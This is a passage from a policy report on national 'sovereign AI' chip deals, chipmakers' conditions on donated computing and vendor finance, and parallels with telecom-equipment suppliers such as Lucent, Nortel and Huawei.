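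OpenAI's part was called Stargate UK. The British government welcomed the plan, though OpenAI had said only that it would explore using up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 later. By July 2026 OpenAI had shelved the project on its own initiative, which Meinhardt and colleagues call "a sharp blow to Britain's sovereign AI ambitions".

The computers the government paid for itself are smaller, but they already exist. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in July 2025 and cost £225 million, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, less than 5% of the 120,000. Dawn in Cambridge uses Intel accelerators, and in January 2026 the government announced £36 million to expand the Cambridge centre with AMD accelerators. Britain has thus spread its public purchases across three chip designers while seeking private investment from one of them.

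The five cases differ a good deal in how much had happened by early December 2026.

| Country | Announced | Licensed, financed or budgeted | Built or running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips, some in the US; up to 1 GW with AMD | US licence for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s; state loans of up to $667 million | AMD chips serving customers; first 100 MW at Oxagon under construction |
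| UAE | 5 GW campus; reportedly 500,000 chips a year | US licence for 35,000, then no licence needed | Two buildings for 200 MW; chips arriving since May 2026 |
| Germany | 10,000 Nvidia chips | €1 billion partnership | Nearly 10,000 chips |
| South Korea | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips, up to 50,000 for the government | About 28,000 in government budgets | First 13,000 due to enter service from 2026 |
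| United Kingdom | 120,000 Nvidia chips; up to 31,000 for Stargate UK | Private contracts; £225 million for Isambard-AI | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI; Stargate UK shelved |

The German project had the smallest announced target and came closest to meeting it. This may be because a single company ran it, using its own money and an existing building. The Gulf projects needed new power lines, American licences and, in the UAE's case, air defences.

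### Huawei's accelerators at home

The Chinese government has a national supplier, Huawei. Huawei's best-known accelerator, the Ascend 910C, puts two processors in one package. Each 910C is about a third as fast as one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so Huawei connects many of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 and can do about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 180 quadrillion for an Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Outside analysts estimate that the Huawei system uses about four times as much electricity as Nvidia's rack, which matters less in China than in countries where power is scarce.

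Chinese officials have reserved part of the market for chips like these, which is more valuable than anything Nvidia gets from its memoranda. According to press reports, they told state-funded data centres in late 2025 to use only domestic accelerators, and to remove foreign ones from sites that were less than 30% built. They also added Huawei's chips to an official procurement list. Some local governments cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that run domestic chips, which offsets some of the cost of the extra power that Huawei's systems need.

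Huawei seems to have had a chance to influence China's policy on Nvidia chips. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that regulators had called in Huawei and other Chinese designers to compare their products with the chips Nvidia could still sell in China. The regulators concluded that the domestic chips were good enough, then told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's models. The US Commerce Department similarly asked Nvidia's general counsel for help with licence terms, and in both cases the company consulted had a great deal to gain. But China had been trying to replace foreign chips for a decade, and American restrictions gave it an urgent reason to continue. Huawei's advice therefore probably affected the timing of the decision more than its outcome.

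Supply limits how far the policy can go. BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending American export controls, so he had reason to choose a low estimate. But Nvidia still held 34% of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026, which suggests that domestic designers could not yet meet demand.

### Huawei's offers abroad

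Huawei has long sold telecom equipment worldwide, but it has struggled to sell accelerators outside China. On 19 May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would be the first to build a national AI system on Huawei's Ascend chips, with 3,000 of them by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement the next day. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, and the trade ministry described the project as a private one.

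Six days before that announcement, BIS had warned that using Ascend chips could break American export rules because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. Malaysia also wanted to keep buying from Nvidia. That July, the press reported that Huawei had offered older Ascend chips, in the low thousands, to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, apparently without making a sale. If Huawei had few chips to spare, it could not have built a campus in Abu Dhabi even with the UAE's full support.

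American companies and officials nevertheless cite competition from Huawei as the reason to sell abroad quickly. This argument is stronger for the future than for 2025, because a country that turned Nvidia down in 2025 would more likely have waited, bought from AMD or rented from a cloud company than bought from Huawei.

### How a deal changes later policy

Partnerships can commit a government to later spending. Saudi Arabia has agreed to finance grid connections for forty times as much computing as its first loan for GPUs will cover. Once the power lines are built, officials will find it hard to justify leaving the land beside them empty. The connections can serve AMD's chips, Nvidia's chips or a factory equally well, so they leave the government more freedom than spending the same sum on accelerators would. In South Korea, by contrast, the budget came before the partnership.

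A public target can also outlast the reason for it. A ministry that has promised 50,000 GPUs will seem to have failed if it buys 30,000, even if those are newer chips that can do the same work. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, warns that sovereign AI can lead to duplicated or stranded public investment, meaning money spent on systems that few people end up using.

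The UAE has tied itself most closely to one country's suppliers. *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (Essaid, 2026) quotes the UAE's ambassador as saying, "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying." He was speaking of American technology in general, but Nvidia supplies most of the chips. G42 had already given up Huawei equipment to get American chips by the time Microsoft invested in it in 2024. Humain is in a somewhat better position because it also uses AMD's chips.

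Officials may also have a personal or institutional stake in a project. The Saudi crown prince chairs Humain, and the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairs G42. An official who thinks the money would be better spent elsewhere would have to say so to one of the most powerful people in the country. Germany's stake in Deutsche Telekom is a much milder case, since the company would be large and profitable without its AI cloud.

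These agreements most clearly affected later policy in the United States. In July 2026 BIS justified allowing chip exports to the UAE without a licence partly as consistent with the May 2025 agreement. Officials had argued over whether to license G42, partly because it might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new rule would leave no room for that debate. The public had no formal chance to comment beforehand because the 2018 export control law exempts such rules from the usual procedure.

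Nvidia had an interest in the rule easing export controls for the UAE and had pushed for faster approvals in 2025, but the evidence that it caused the change is weak. The rule also covers military equipment, satellites and civil nuclear technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified it mainly by citing the UAE's help against Iran, including in the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026. The war started too late to explain the 2025 agreement, but it is a good explanation for why the US government went further a year later. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, which gave Washington another reason to keep the deal.

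Senator Warren suspects a different motive. She said that the Emirati royal behind both G42 and the investment company MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. If so, the president's family had a financial link to one of the main beneficiaries of the rule. If that link affected the rule, a buyer of chips rather than a chipmaker would have influenced the policy, and Nvidia would have benefited without doing anything.

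### Dependence and capacity

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that sovereign AI products more often shift a country's dependence than remove it. A national telecom operator may replace an American cloud company, but the country still relies on the same chips and software and remains subject to American export rules. Packages that cover everything from the servers to the models may deepen the dependence, because they add to the cost of switching to AMD or Intel. Nearly all the smaller firms that sell "sovereign" services also depend on foreign chips, cloud services or models.

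Tanner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to skilled people. They find that almost no country could supply all of it. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government works out where it depends on others, fixes what it can, uses several suppliers, and writes technical standards into its contracts so that it can move its work elsewhere.

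Both groups disclose ties to the industry. Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the four researchers consults for Google. Brookings receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC. The advice to accept some dependence on American suppliers suits these donors, but it is hard to dispute, because nobody has shown how Ecuador or even Germany could make its own advanced accelerators within a few years. The HAI researchers' warning about lock-in also goes against Nvidia's interests.

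The deals can benefit local developers. Meinhardt and colleagues say that many projects give them their first real access to GPUs, after years at "the back of the line". A university that can train a model on a national computer now is better off than one hoping to use a Korean or Emirati chip in 2035. Whether a deal has this effect depends on who gets to use the machines, and 50 of Humain's 84 megawatts are for an American customer.

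Chips inside a country are also harder to take away than a service from abroad. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US government told Anthropic in June 2026 to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. A ministry with its own GPUs and an open model could have carried on working. The US government could still block sales of replacement GPUs, but the ministry would have a few years to find an alternative instead of a few days. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries keep the ability to run models at home, use open models as a hedge, and negotiate guarantees of access, even though few can afford to train leading models themselves.

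Chips do little for a country that lacks the other ingredients, however. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, express this in a model of how a government might divide its budget. Both work for the consultancy Accenture, though they write in a personal capacity. They score a country's data and computing power from 0 to 1, and calculate its control over AI models roughly as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

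control over models = effect of spending on models + θ × data × computing power

Here θ stands for how strongly data and computing power reinforce each other. Because the formula multiplies the two, a gain in one adds little if the other is low. Suppose θ is 1 and a partnership raises a country's computing power from 0.2 to 0.8. If its data score is 0.1, its control over models rises by only 0.06. If its data score is 0.5, the same chips raise it by 0.30, five times as much. These scores are invented, and nobody can measure such things precisely. But the formula gives a ministry a reason to spend part of its budget on collecting and cleaning text in its own language before it orders more GPUs.

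The claim that these partnerships give governments bargaining power is harder to defend. Some governments clearly had it. The UAE obtained better treatment than any of its neighbours, and became the only country in its export-control group that belongs to none of the international export-control regimes. But it secured this with a military partnership and a promise of $1.4 trillion, both of which it could offer before the first chip arrived. South Korea's memory industry and Germany's manufacturers are similar advantages that did not come from chip deals.

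For most countries, bargaining power would have to come from being able to buy elsewhere. That power is greatest before a government signs, while AMD and the cloud companies still hope to win the order, and it shrinks as the government's engineers come to rely on CUDA. Meinhardt and colleagues note that a government may do better by renting computing power from a big cloud company, which can negotiate with Nvidia on more equal terms. The government would then depend on the cloud company, but it could end a two-year rental contract more easily than it could replace 10,000 accelerators.

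## Conditions attached to money and donated computing

A funding condition is something a recipient must do or avoid to get or keep support. Some conditions are written into a contract, grant notice or export licence, but unwritten ones can still apply in practice. For example, free time on Nvidia's cloud only helps researchers whose programs run on Nvidia's chips.

Chipmakers attach conditions to gifts, investments and guarantees. The buyer's government sets conditions in its tenders by specifying which chips qualify. The seller's government, usually the United States, can ask for something in return for a licence or a loan. The source of each condition matters because a chipmaker may dislike what its own government asks for.

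### Gifts to public research

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot gives American researchers and teachers free computing for AI. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, launched it in January 2024 with ten other agencies and nearly 25 companies and non-profits. Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure* reports that $24 million of Nvidia's $30 million contribution was computing. FedTech (2024) lists the computing as 1,000 node-months, each the use of one server for a month, and adds 1,000 software seats worth $4.5 million.

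That is $4,500 a seat, the same as the starting price of a year's licence to use Nvidia's NeMo software in a finished product. Nvidia therefore seems to have valued the software at list price, although an extra copy costs the company almost nothing. The computing is equivalent to running about 42 servers for the pilot's two years, or about 330 GPUs at the usual eight per server.

*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) sets out the programme's rules. Researchers must share their results openly. At least two reviewers judge each proposal, and a committee then matches the successful ones to machines. Every organisation that provides resources has a representative on that committee. This gives donors a chance to favour some projects, although the committee does need people who know what each machine can do. Researchers who want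 only government-funded machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the other partners, which would suit, for example, a team studying how to track Nvidia's chips.

By September 2025, Nvidia's cloud was "on pause" in the NAIRR programme, as were Amazon's and Google's. Nvidia's standard cloud agreement lets the company end a free or academic offer at any time, after which normal charges apply. Customers also need Nvidia's written approval to publish the results of security tests on the service. Nvidia states in its terms for shared trial systems that it monitors how customers use them. NAIRR researchers may have had better terms, but Nvidia's agreement with the NSF doesn't seem to be public.

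The gift also needed public money to be useful. According to UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*, the NSF paid the centre to provide IT support to research groups using Nvidia's cloud.

The government's purchases probably tied researchers to Nvidia more than the gift did. The federally supported machines that Michael and Middelkoop list contain about 3,460 Nvidia GPUs, roughly ten times the donated capacity, and 336 Intel accelerators. The list also includes a few machines from smaller designers such as Cerebras. It includes no AMD accelerators by name, though some of the mixed systems may contain them.

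In August 2025 the NSF and Nvidia jointly funded Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, to build fully open AI models for scientists. Ai2 (2025) puts the NSF's share at $75 million and Nvidia's at $77 million. Nvidia's share consists of "technology, resources, and expertise", according to CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models*, so it may include little cash. The NSF's announcement doesn't break down Nvidia's share.

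Nvidia's contribution more plausibly affected how large a model Ai2 could build than whether the model would be open. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because they create demand for its chips, but Ai2 had released its first fully open model in early 2024, and the White House had called for more open models a month before the award. The NSF says that the cost of powerful models now exceeds university budgets and limits the topics that academics can explore. Donated computing could therefore widen the choice of topics or draw researchers towards those that need many chips.

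A newer programme relies on donors even more. The NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) offers about $100 million for around ten hubs, each serving one state or region. Each hub would get $4 million to $12 million over five years for staff, training and courses, but nothing for computing. Applicants must get the computing from companies, donors, universities or state governments, and document commitments for the full five years. The NSF says Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell intend to help. An applicant whose state offers no money would find it hard to refuse a chipmaker's offer. The NSF encourages hubs to provide several kinds of chips, but doesn't require it.

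Nvidia compares the hubs to its 2020 partnership with the University of Florida, which it calls "a national model". Nvidia gave $25 million in hardware, software, training and services for the partnership, and its co-founder Chris Malachowsky, a graduate of the university, gave another $25 million. The university contributed $20 million, and has since approved about $24 million to upgrade its supercomputer with newer Nvidia systems. It might have bought Nvidia systems without the gift, as most universities do.

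### What a grant of hardware costs the giver

In a hypothetical case, a chipmaker announces a $20 million grant to a public research centre, half in cash and half in the form of 250 of its own accelerators, valued at their list price of $40,000 each. Each accelerator costs $10,000 to produce, which gives a margin of 75%, about the same as Nvidia's average.

| | Announced value | Cost to a vendor with chips to spare | Cost to a sold-out vendor |
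|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 250 accelerators | $10 million | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| Total | $20 million | $12.5 million | $20 million |

When a sold-out vendor donates chips, it gives up their full price, because another customer would have bought them. If that customer would have got a discount, the vendor gives up a little less.

The grant creates running costs for the centre, although it doesn't oblige the centre to buy anything. Suppose it includes 250 chips and one year of software, and the centre uses the chips for five years. At $4,500 per chip per year, software for the other four years would cost $4.5 million. Electricity would cost about $330,000 a year if each chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

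After five years, the centre has to replace its chips. The vendor's new ones cost $10 million. A rival offers equally good ones for $8 million, but rewriting and testing the centre's programs for them would cost another $3 million, so the centre stays with the vendor. The rival would have to charge less than $7 million to win the order.

The centre has now paid the vendor $14.5 million for software and new chips. About $12 million of that is profit, almost as much as the grant would cost a vendor with spare chips. But the grant led to that profit only if the centre would otherwise have started with the rival's chips. If the centre's programs already depended on the vendor's software, it would probably have bought the vendor's chips anyway, and the vendor gave away chips it could have sold.

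If Nvidia's $77 million contribution to Ai2 consisted entirely of hardware valued at list price, the hardware would have cost about $19 million to produce. The true cost is probably higher, because Nvidia has to pay the experts and could have sold the hardware. The difference between announced value and cost is probably also smaller for the NAIRR gift, since Nvidia has rented much of its cloud capacity from other companies.

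### Investments and guarantees

Vendor finance means loans, guarantees or investments that a seller provides to help a customer buy the seller's products. For example, Nvidia has promised to rent $36 billion of computing power from smaller cloud companies, which makes lenders more willing to finance those companies' chip purchases.

Some of the terms are public because one party is a listed company. The American cloud company CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025 that Nvidia had to buy its unsold capacity until April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. The following month, AMD agreed to let OpenAI acquire up to 160 million AMD shares in stages as OpenAI deploys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises.

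Less is public about private companies. Nvidia said in September 2025 that it would invest £500 million in Nscale, one of the cloud companies due to install its GPUs in Britain. Without seeing the investment agreement, outsiders can't tell whether Nscale promised to buy only Nvidia's chips. A government that consults a local cloud company may be consulting a firm that Nvidia partly owns. That could give Nvidia indirect influence, but a cloud company that wants cheaper chips has reasons to disagree with Nvidia.

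Chipmakers can also set conditions that support public policy. Nvidia's new Fleet Intelligence requirement for smaller foreign cloud companies, for example, should make exported chips easier to track.

### Whether tenders fit one supplier

A government can write a tender that names no company but that only one company can win. For example, it can ask for software that only works with CUDA, or set a memory size that only one chip has. European Union procurement law generally forbids specifications that name a particular make. A buyer may name a make if it can't describe what it needs in any other way, but it must add "or equivalent".

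India's tender for AI computing did not require Nvidia chips. In August 2024 the IndiaAI Mission invited companies to supply computing that researchers and start-ups could rent at subsidised prices. It asked for "AI compute units" with a minimum speed and memory, then lowered both minimums after possible bidders objected. Chips from AMD, Intel and Amazon also qualified. Even so, about 14,400 (77%) of the 18,693 chips that the selected companies offered in January 2025 were Nvidia H100s or H200s. The most likely reason is that the bidders were mostly cloud and data-centre companies, which had to offer chips that their customers could already program.

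Performance tests can favour an existing supplier in a less obvious way. For the JUPITER supercomputer, the German research centre at Jülich asked bidders to commit to running times on a set of test programs, many drawn from its users' scientific work. Programmers had already adapted many of these programs to the Nvidia GPUs in the centre's previous machine. A rival would have had to do that work before bidding. But a buyer has good reason to test how well a machine runs its users' programs, and in other tenders the EU's joint supercomputing body chose AMD accelerators, for LUMI in Finland and for Alice Recoque, a French machine still under construction.

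A requirement with no technical purpose would be stronger evidence of a rigged tender, especially if it first appeared in a letter from the supplier. Neither the Indian nor the German tender has an obvious example of such a requirement.

### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), companies form a group and offer a package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications. If the department approves the package, American officials promote it to foreign governments and companies. A buyer can still take only some of the layers.

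Approval could help a chipmaker because officials may then introduce the group to foreign ministries, prioritise its export licence applications and refer it to federal lenders. Applicants can also say whether they want loans, guarantees or government investment. Approval does not ensure any of this support, a licence or a sale.

The government asks for several things in return:

- **American content:** at least 51% of the hardware's value should come from manufacturing in the United States, although officials can approve a package with less.
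- **American models:** Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that owns an AI model. For an open model, it's enough if an American company installs and supports it.
- **No Chinese partners:** the group can't include companies from China or other "countries of concern", or use open models from them.

The content rule doesn't suit Nvidia particularly well. It measures manufacturing rather than design, so chips made in TSMC's Taiwanese factories may count for little. Intel has more to gain because it manufactures in the United States. The ban on Chinese partners suits every American chipmaker because it keeps Huawei out of the packages. Applicants have a stronger case if their target country might otherwise buy Chinese technology, which gives them a reason to emphasise that threat.

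The programme lets foreign companies be the main suppliers of hardware or models only in exceptional cases, and only for their home countries. It calls companies that qualify "National Champion Enterprises". *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026) uses almost the same phrase for the American companies that the administration reportedly planned to promote.

The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications by July. On 16 November the Commerce Department approved the first 33 groups under the renamed American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) found that 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 groups. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reported that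 from 30 November companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering all five layers. It is too early to say whether the programme has changed any country's purchases.

### Foreign investment in return for chip licences

In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a much broader condition. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would need American permission for virtually all exports of accelerators. Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026) reported that even close allies would have had to invest more in American data centres to buy large quantities.

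The department sent the draft to other agencies in late February and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason. Freifeld quotes an official who said the "supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft". Nvidia's interest in the investment requirement was less clear than its interest in avoiding licences. The requirement would have made chips more expensive for foreign buyers, but the data centres they built in America would also have needed accelerators.

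The investment requirement had not returned by early December. On 16 November, the day the department approved the 33 export groups, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a new rule on chip exports, which took effect three days later. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, mentions no investment requirement in its summary of the rule. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion rule. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies there. These new requirements make priority in licensing, one of the export programme's benefits, more valuable.

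The rule also sets a condition that applies after chips are sold. A data centre needs a licence if it uses them to provide computing above a threshold of about 760 H100s to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so chipmakers and cloud companies can still try to change the details.

Washington can also ask for investment without a general rule, as its agreement with the UAE showed.

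### Evidence of changed research or policy

No public evidence shows that a chipmaker's condition has changed what publicly funded researchers study or what a government decided. If one has affected research, it most likely did so through the NAIRR committee, where donors sit beside officials. The programme publishes the title, summary and computing allocation of each successful project. It doesn't appear to do the same for rejected ones, so outsiders can't check whether donors turned away projects that reviewers had approved. If the successful projects did favour donors' interests, that could also be because researchers avoid proposing work they expect a donor to dislike.

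The state and regional hubs are the most plausible example of chipmakers affecting policy. The NSF chose to pay for people and leave others to provide the machines, which gives chipmakers a larger role. Nvidia stood to benefit from this design, knew the agency well from NAIRR, and now presents its Florida partnership as the model. But no published request from Nvidia asking for it has emerged, and the NSF attributes the design to the administration's research priorities and the growing role of industry and philanthropy in funding science. The NSF also had only $100 million for ten hubs, which could not have bought much computing.

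The export programme may be easier to test for company influence because the Commerce Department asked for comments before it wrote the rules. SEMI (2025), a chip industry trade association, responded that December, four months before the call for proposals. Comparing the responses with the final terms could show whether companies obtained particular clauses, such as the exceptions to the 51% rule.

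Conditions set by the American government have changed what some buyers do. G42, for example, gave up Huawei equipment. Nvidia gained from that decision, but the bargaining power came from the government's control over export licences.

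## Comparison with telecom-equipment makers

Governments bought telephone exchanges for most of a century before anyone offered them an AI factory, and the outcomes of many of those deals are known. Like accelerators, telecom equipment is expensive, few officials understand it, and ministers call it strategic. Telecom is arguably a closer precedent than the oil concessions that Yew and colleagues chose, because a network supplier brings technology into a country instead of taking a resource out.

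### National monopolies and their suppliers

Until the 1980s, a state monopoly ran the telephone network in nearly every European country and bought most of its equipment from domestic companies. The economist Eli Noam, in *Telecommunications Policy on Two Sides of the Atlantic* (1984), called the alliance around these monopolies the postal-industrial complex. It included the monopolies, their suppliers, the trade unions, much of the political left, and rural and poor customers who feared losing cheap service.

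The monopoly was almost the only buyer of exchanges in its country, and in most countries the four largest manufacturers had more than 90% of the equipment market. Noam reasons that a single buyer and a few sellers earn most by cooperating. The suppliers did not have to compete hard, and the monopoly could recover the cost from subscribers, who had no other provider. The monopoly kept foreign companies out by not buying from them, by developing new technology jointly with domestic firms, and by organising the technical standards itself.

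*The Benefits of Completing the Internal Market for Telecommunication Equipment* (Müller, 1988), a study for the European Commission, estimated what this cost. Belgium paid 120% more for exchanges than the competitive world price, West Germany and Italy 100% more, France 50% more and Britain 40% more. Imports met much less than a tenth of demand. Müller estimated that West Germany could save at most about 1.05 billion ECU, the European Community's unit of account, on a 1985 equipment market of 3.6 billion. He warned that these were rough figures from industry experts. Some countries paid for research separately while others included it in the price, and world prices may have been too low to cover any research.

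The alliance also had a doctrine of sovereignty. In a 1978 report for the French president, Simon Nora and Alain Minc treated the American computer company IBM as a threat to French independence and argued that the state should use its hold over telecommunications to bargain with such companies. According to Noam's *International Telecommunications in Transition*, equipment makers supported the idea because it created a presumption in favour of subsidies and protection. Sovereign AI is similar, except that Nvidia is both the American supplier that poses the danger and the seller of the remedy, which in 1978 came from domestic firms.

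Neither Noam nor Müller cites a dated letter in which a manufacturer asked for any of this. The manufacturers may not have needed to ask, since governments insisted on keeping telecom factories at home. Many of the experts involved were probably sincere. Cowhey (2009), in *The international telecommunications regime*, describes an international community of specialists whose shared beliefs supported the national monopolies. This is structural power in Lindblom's sense, with some of Lukes's third face of power, and it lasted long enough to count as capture even in the strict sense.

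Equipment makers' requests to government become visible in the 1980s, when Britain began to open its market. British Telecom wanted to buy Mitel, a Canadian maker of office switchboards, and nearly the whole British equipment industry objected. The competition authority allowed the purchase on tough conditions, which the government then waived. The industry had more success in 1984, when British Telecom and IBM applied to run a data-network service together. About a hundred computer and communications companies protested, and the government refused the licence. Suppliers could evidently still win when they acted together, but no longer reliably.

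The suppliers lost ground to foreign competitors despite being protected. Britain's share of the world market for telecom equipment fell from 25% in 1960 to 5% in 1980, and its main new exchange, System X, cost far more to develop than its makers expected and attracted no export orders. European computer and component companies spent about $3.7 billion on research in 1982, more than twice as much as the Japanese, who still overtook them. Müller reports that British Telecom's equipment prices fell significantly once it abandoned what he calls its "court suppliers".

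The closest current parallel is in China rather than the United States. The Chinese government reserves part of its market for Huawei's accelerators, much as the West German government once reserved telephone-exchange orders for German manufacturers.

### The loans of Lucent and Nortel

Lucent, formerly the equipment business of the American telephone company AT&T, and its Canadian rival Nortel lent customers the money to buy networks from them, often at the customers' request. Lucent explained in its *Form 10-K* (2001), an annual filing with the US financial regulator, that some customers would not let a supplier bid unless it arranged long-term finance, in some cases for more than a billion dollars. Nortel, in its *Form 10-K* for the same year, attributed its lending to the competition of 1999 and 2000.

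| | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Lucent: total loans and guarantees committed, September | $8.1 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Lucent: amount customers had drawn | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Lucent: charges for bad debts and customer finance, fiscal year | $0.5 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Nortel: loans outstanding and promised, December | $5.2 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Nortel: provisions for losses on those loans | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion |

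Both companies had planned to sell the loans to banks and other investors. In 2001 those investors lost interest in buying them, just as the borrowers began to fail, so the suppliers were left holding the debt. Lucent cut its total commitments by a third that year, but customers borrowed another $1 billion under existing commitments. By September Lucent had set aside $2.1 billion to cover losses on the $3.0 billion they had borrowed, which means it expected to lose about 70 cents of each dollar.

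A few customers caused most of the losses. Three projects accounted for about $1.3 billion of Lucent's charges, including those of Winstar, an American company that offered wireless broadband to businesses, and One.Tel, an Australian phone company. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. According to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*, Winstar sued Lucent for $10 billion, alleging that Lucent had caused the bankruptcy by breaking part of a $2 billion financing deal. Lucent denied wrongdoing.

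Close ties to customers can also distort a supplier's accounts. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged Lucent with fraudulently recording about $1.1 billion of revenue in its fiscal year 2000, and also charged a former officer of Winstar, a Lucent customer (SEC, 2004). Lucent agreed to pay a $25 million penalty.

Lucent's *Annual Report 2002* (2002) also lists $2.4 billion in charges for unsellable inventory in fiscal 2001, slightly more than the charges for bad loans. Revenue fell by 26% that year and by 42% the next. A supplier that lends to its customers therefore tends to lose loans and sales at the same time, because a downturn that prevents borrowers from repaying also reduces demand from other customers.

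This lending between companies influenced policy only indirectly, if at all. Many of the borrowers were new local phone companies that a 1996 US law had allowed to compete with the old monopolies, so their lenders gained a stake in how regulators applied that law. Nvidia's rental guarantees to smaller cloud companies give it a similar stake in its customers' survival. But Nvidia could pay the whole $36 billion out of little more than half of one quarter's profit, a far larger cushion than Lucent had.

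### Chinese credit for Huawei's customers

Huawei's customers could borrow from a state bank instead of from Huawei. In 2004 the China Development Bank agreed to provide up to $10 billion over five years, and in 2009 it signed a second agreement with Huawei for $30 billion over the next five. In Light Reading's *Give Them Credit*, a Huawei executive conceded that the company was using credit partly to gain market share, but said this was "not the central purpose".

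AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese lending abroad, has records of three China Development Bank loans that telecom operators were to spend on Huawei's equipment and services. *China Development Bank provides $300 million loan to Oi* documents one to a Brazilian operator in February 2009. The bank lent $1 billion to the Mexican company América Móvil that April (AidData). In May 2011 it lent $400 million to the Indonesian operator Axis, as part of a $1.2 billion package in which Deutsche Bank also took part (AidData). Commercial banks would hardly have joined the Axis loan if they had seen it purely as a political favour.

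The two main figures for the total both come from Huawei, but they conflict. In a letter cited by China Daily (2011), the company wrote that the bank had lent $10 billion to Huawei's customers by February 2011. Four months later, a Huawei spokesman told reporters that customers had tried to borrow $4.25 billion for 35 projects since 2005 and had received only $2.99 billion (Taipei Times, 2011). One figure may cover approved loans and the other money paid out, or they may cover different programmes.

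The spokesman called the smaller sum a minuscule part of the business, and it was less than 3% of sales of more than $110 billion. But the credit could matter more than that percentage suggests, because an operator that borrows to buy its first Huawei network will probably go back to Huawei for extensions and repairs, which it may pay for with its own money. By 2010 Huawei had 15.7% of the world market for operators' network equipment, second to Ericsson's 19.6%. Its equipment was also cheap and technically capable, so nobody can say how much of that share came from the loans.

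The influence behind these loans belonged largely to the Chinese government, which had its own reasons to want exports. The American programme for exporting AI systems has the same basic design, since officials can refer approved groups of companies to federal lenders. Neither arrangement requires the supplier to persuade the buyer's government of anything. The Chinese loans went to operators and do not show that Huawei helped any country write a national technology plan. Such help would have been a closer parallel to the Nvidia executive's role as chair of the OECD's expert group on computing power.

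### The 5G Manifesto

In July 2016 the heads of 17 companies signed the *5G Manifesto for timely deployment of 5G in Europe* (2016). Fifteen were telecom or satellite operators and the other two, Ericsson and Nokia, made equipment. TelecomTV's *European telcos publish their "5G Manifesto"* reports that Günther Oettinger, the European commissioner for digital policy, had invited industry to help shape his 5G plan. Ericsson (2016) described itself as "a key driver" of the document.

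The companies said they would aim for every EU country to have at least one city with 5G by 2020. In return they wanted, among other things:

- grants of €0.5 billion to €1 billion for large trials, and a public venture fund of more than €1 billion;
- orders from hospitals, schools and city governments to get the market started;
- a change in the main goal of telecom regulation, from cheaper prices towards investment;
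- looser rules on net neutrality, the principle that operators should treat all internet traffic alike.

The last request concerned "network slicing", which lets an operator divide one physical network into several virtual ones and promise some customers, such as a power company, better service than others. European regulators had just published draft guidelines on net neutrality, and the signatories argued that these would make slicing legally risky and so were likely to delay investment. Press accounts made this sound more like an ultimatum. Capacity Media's *EU telcos unveil 5G manifesto* reported that the companies claimed the 2020 launch would be impossible unless the rules changed.

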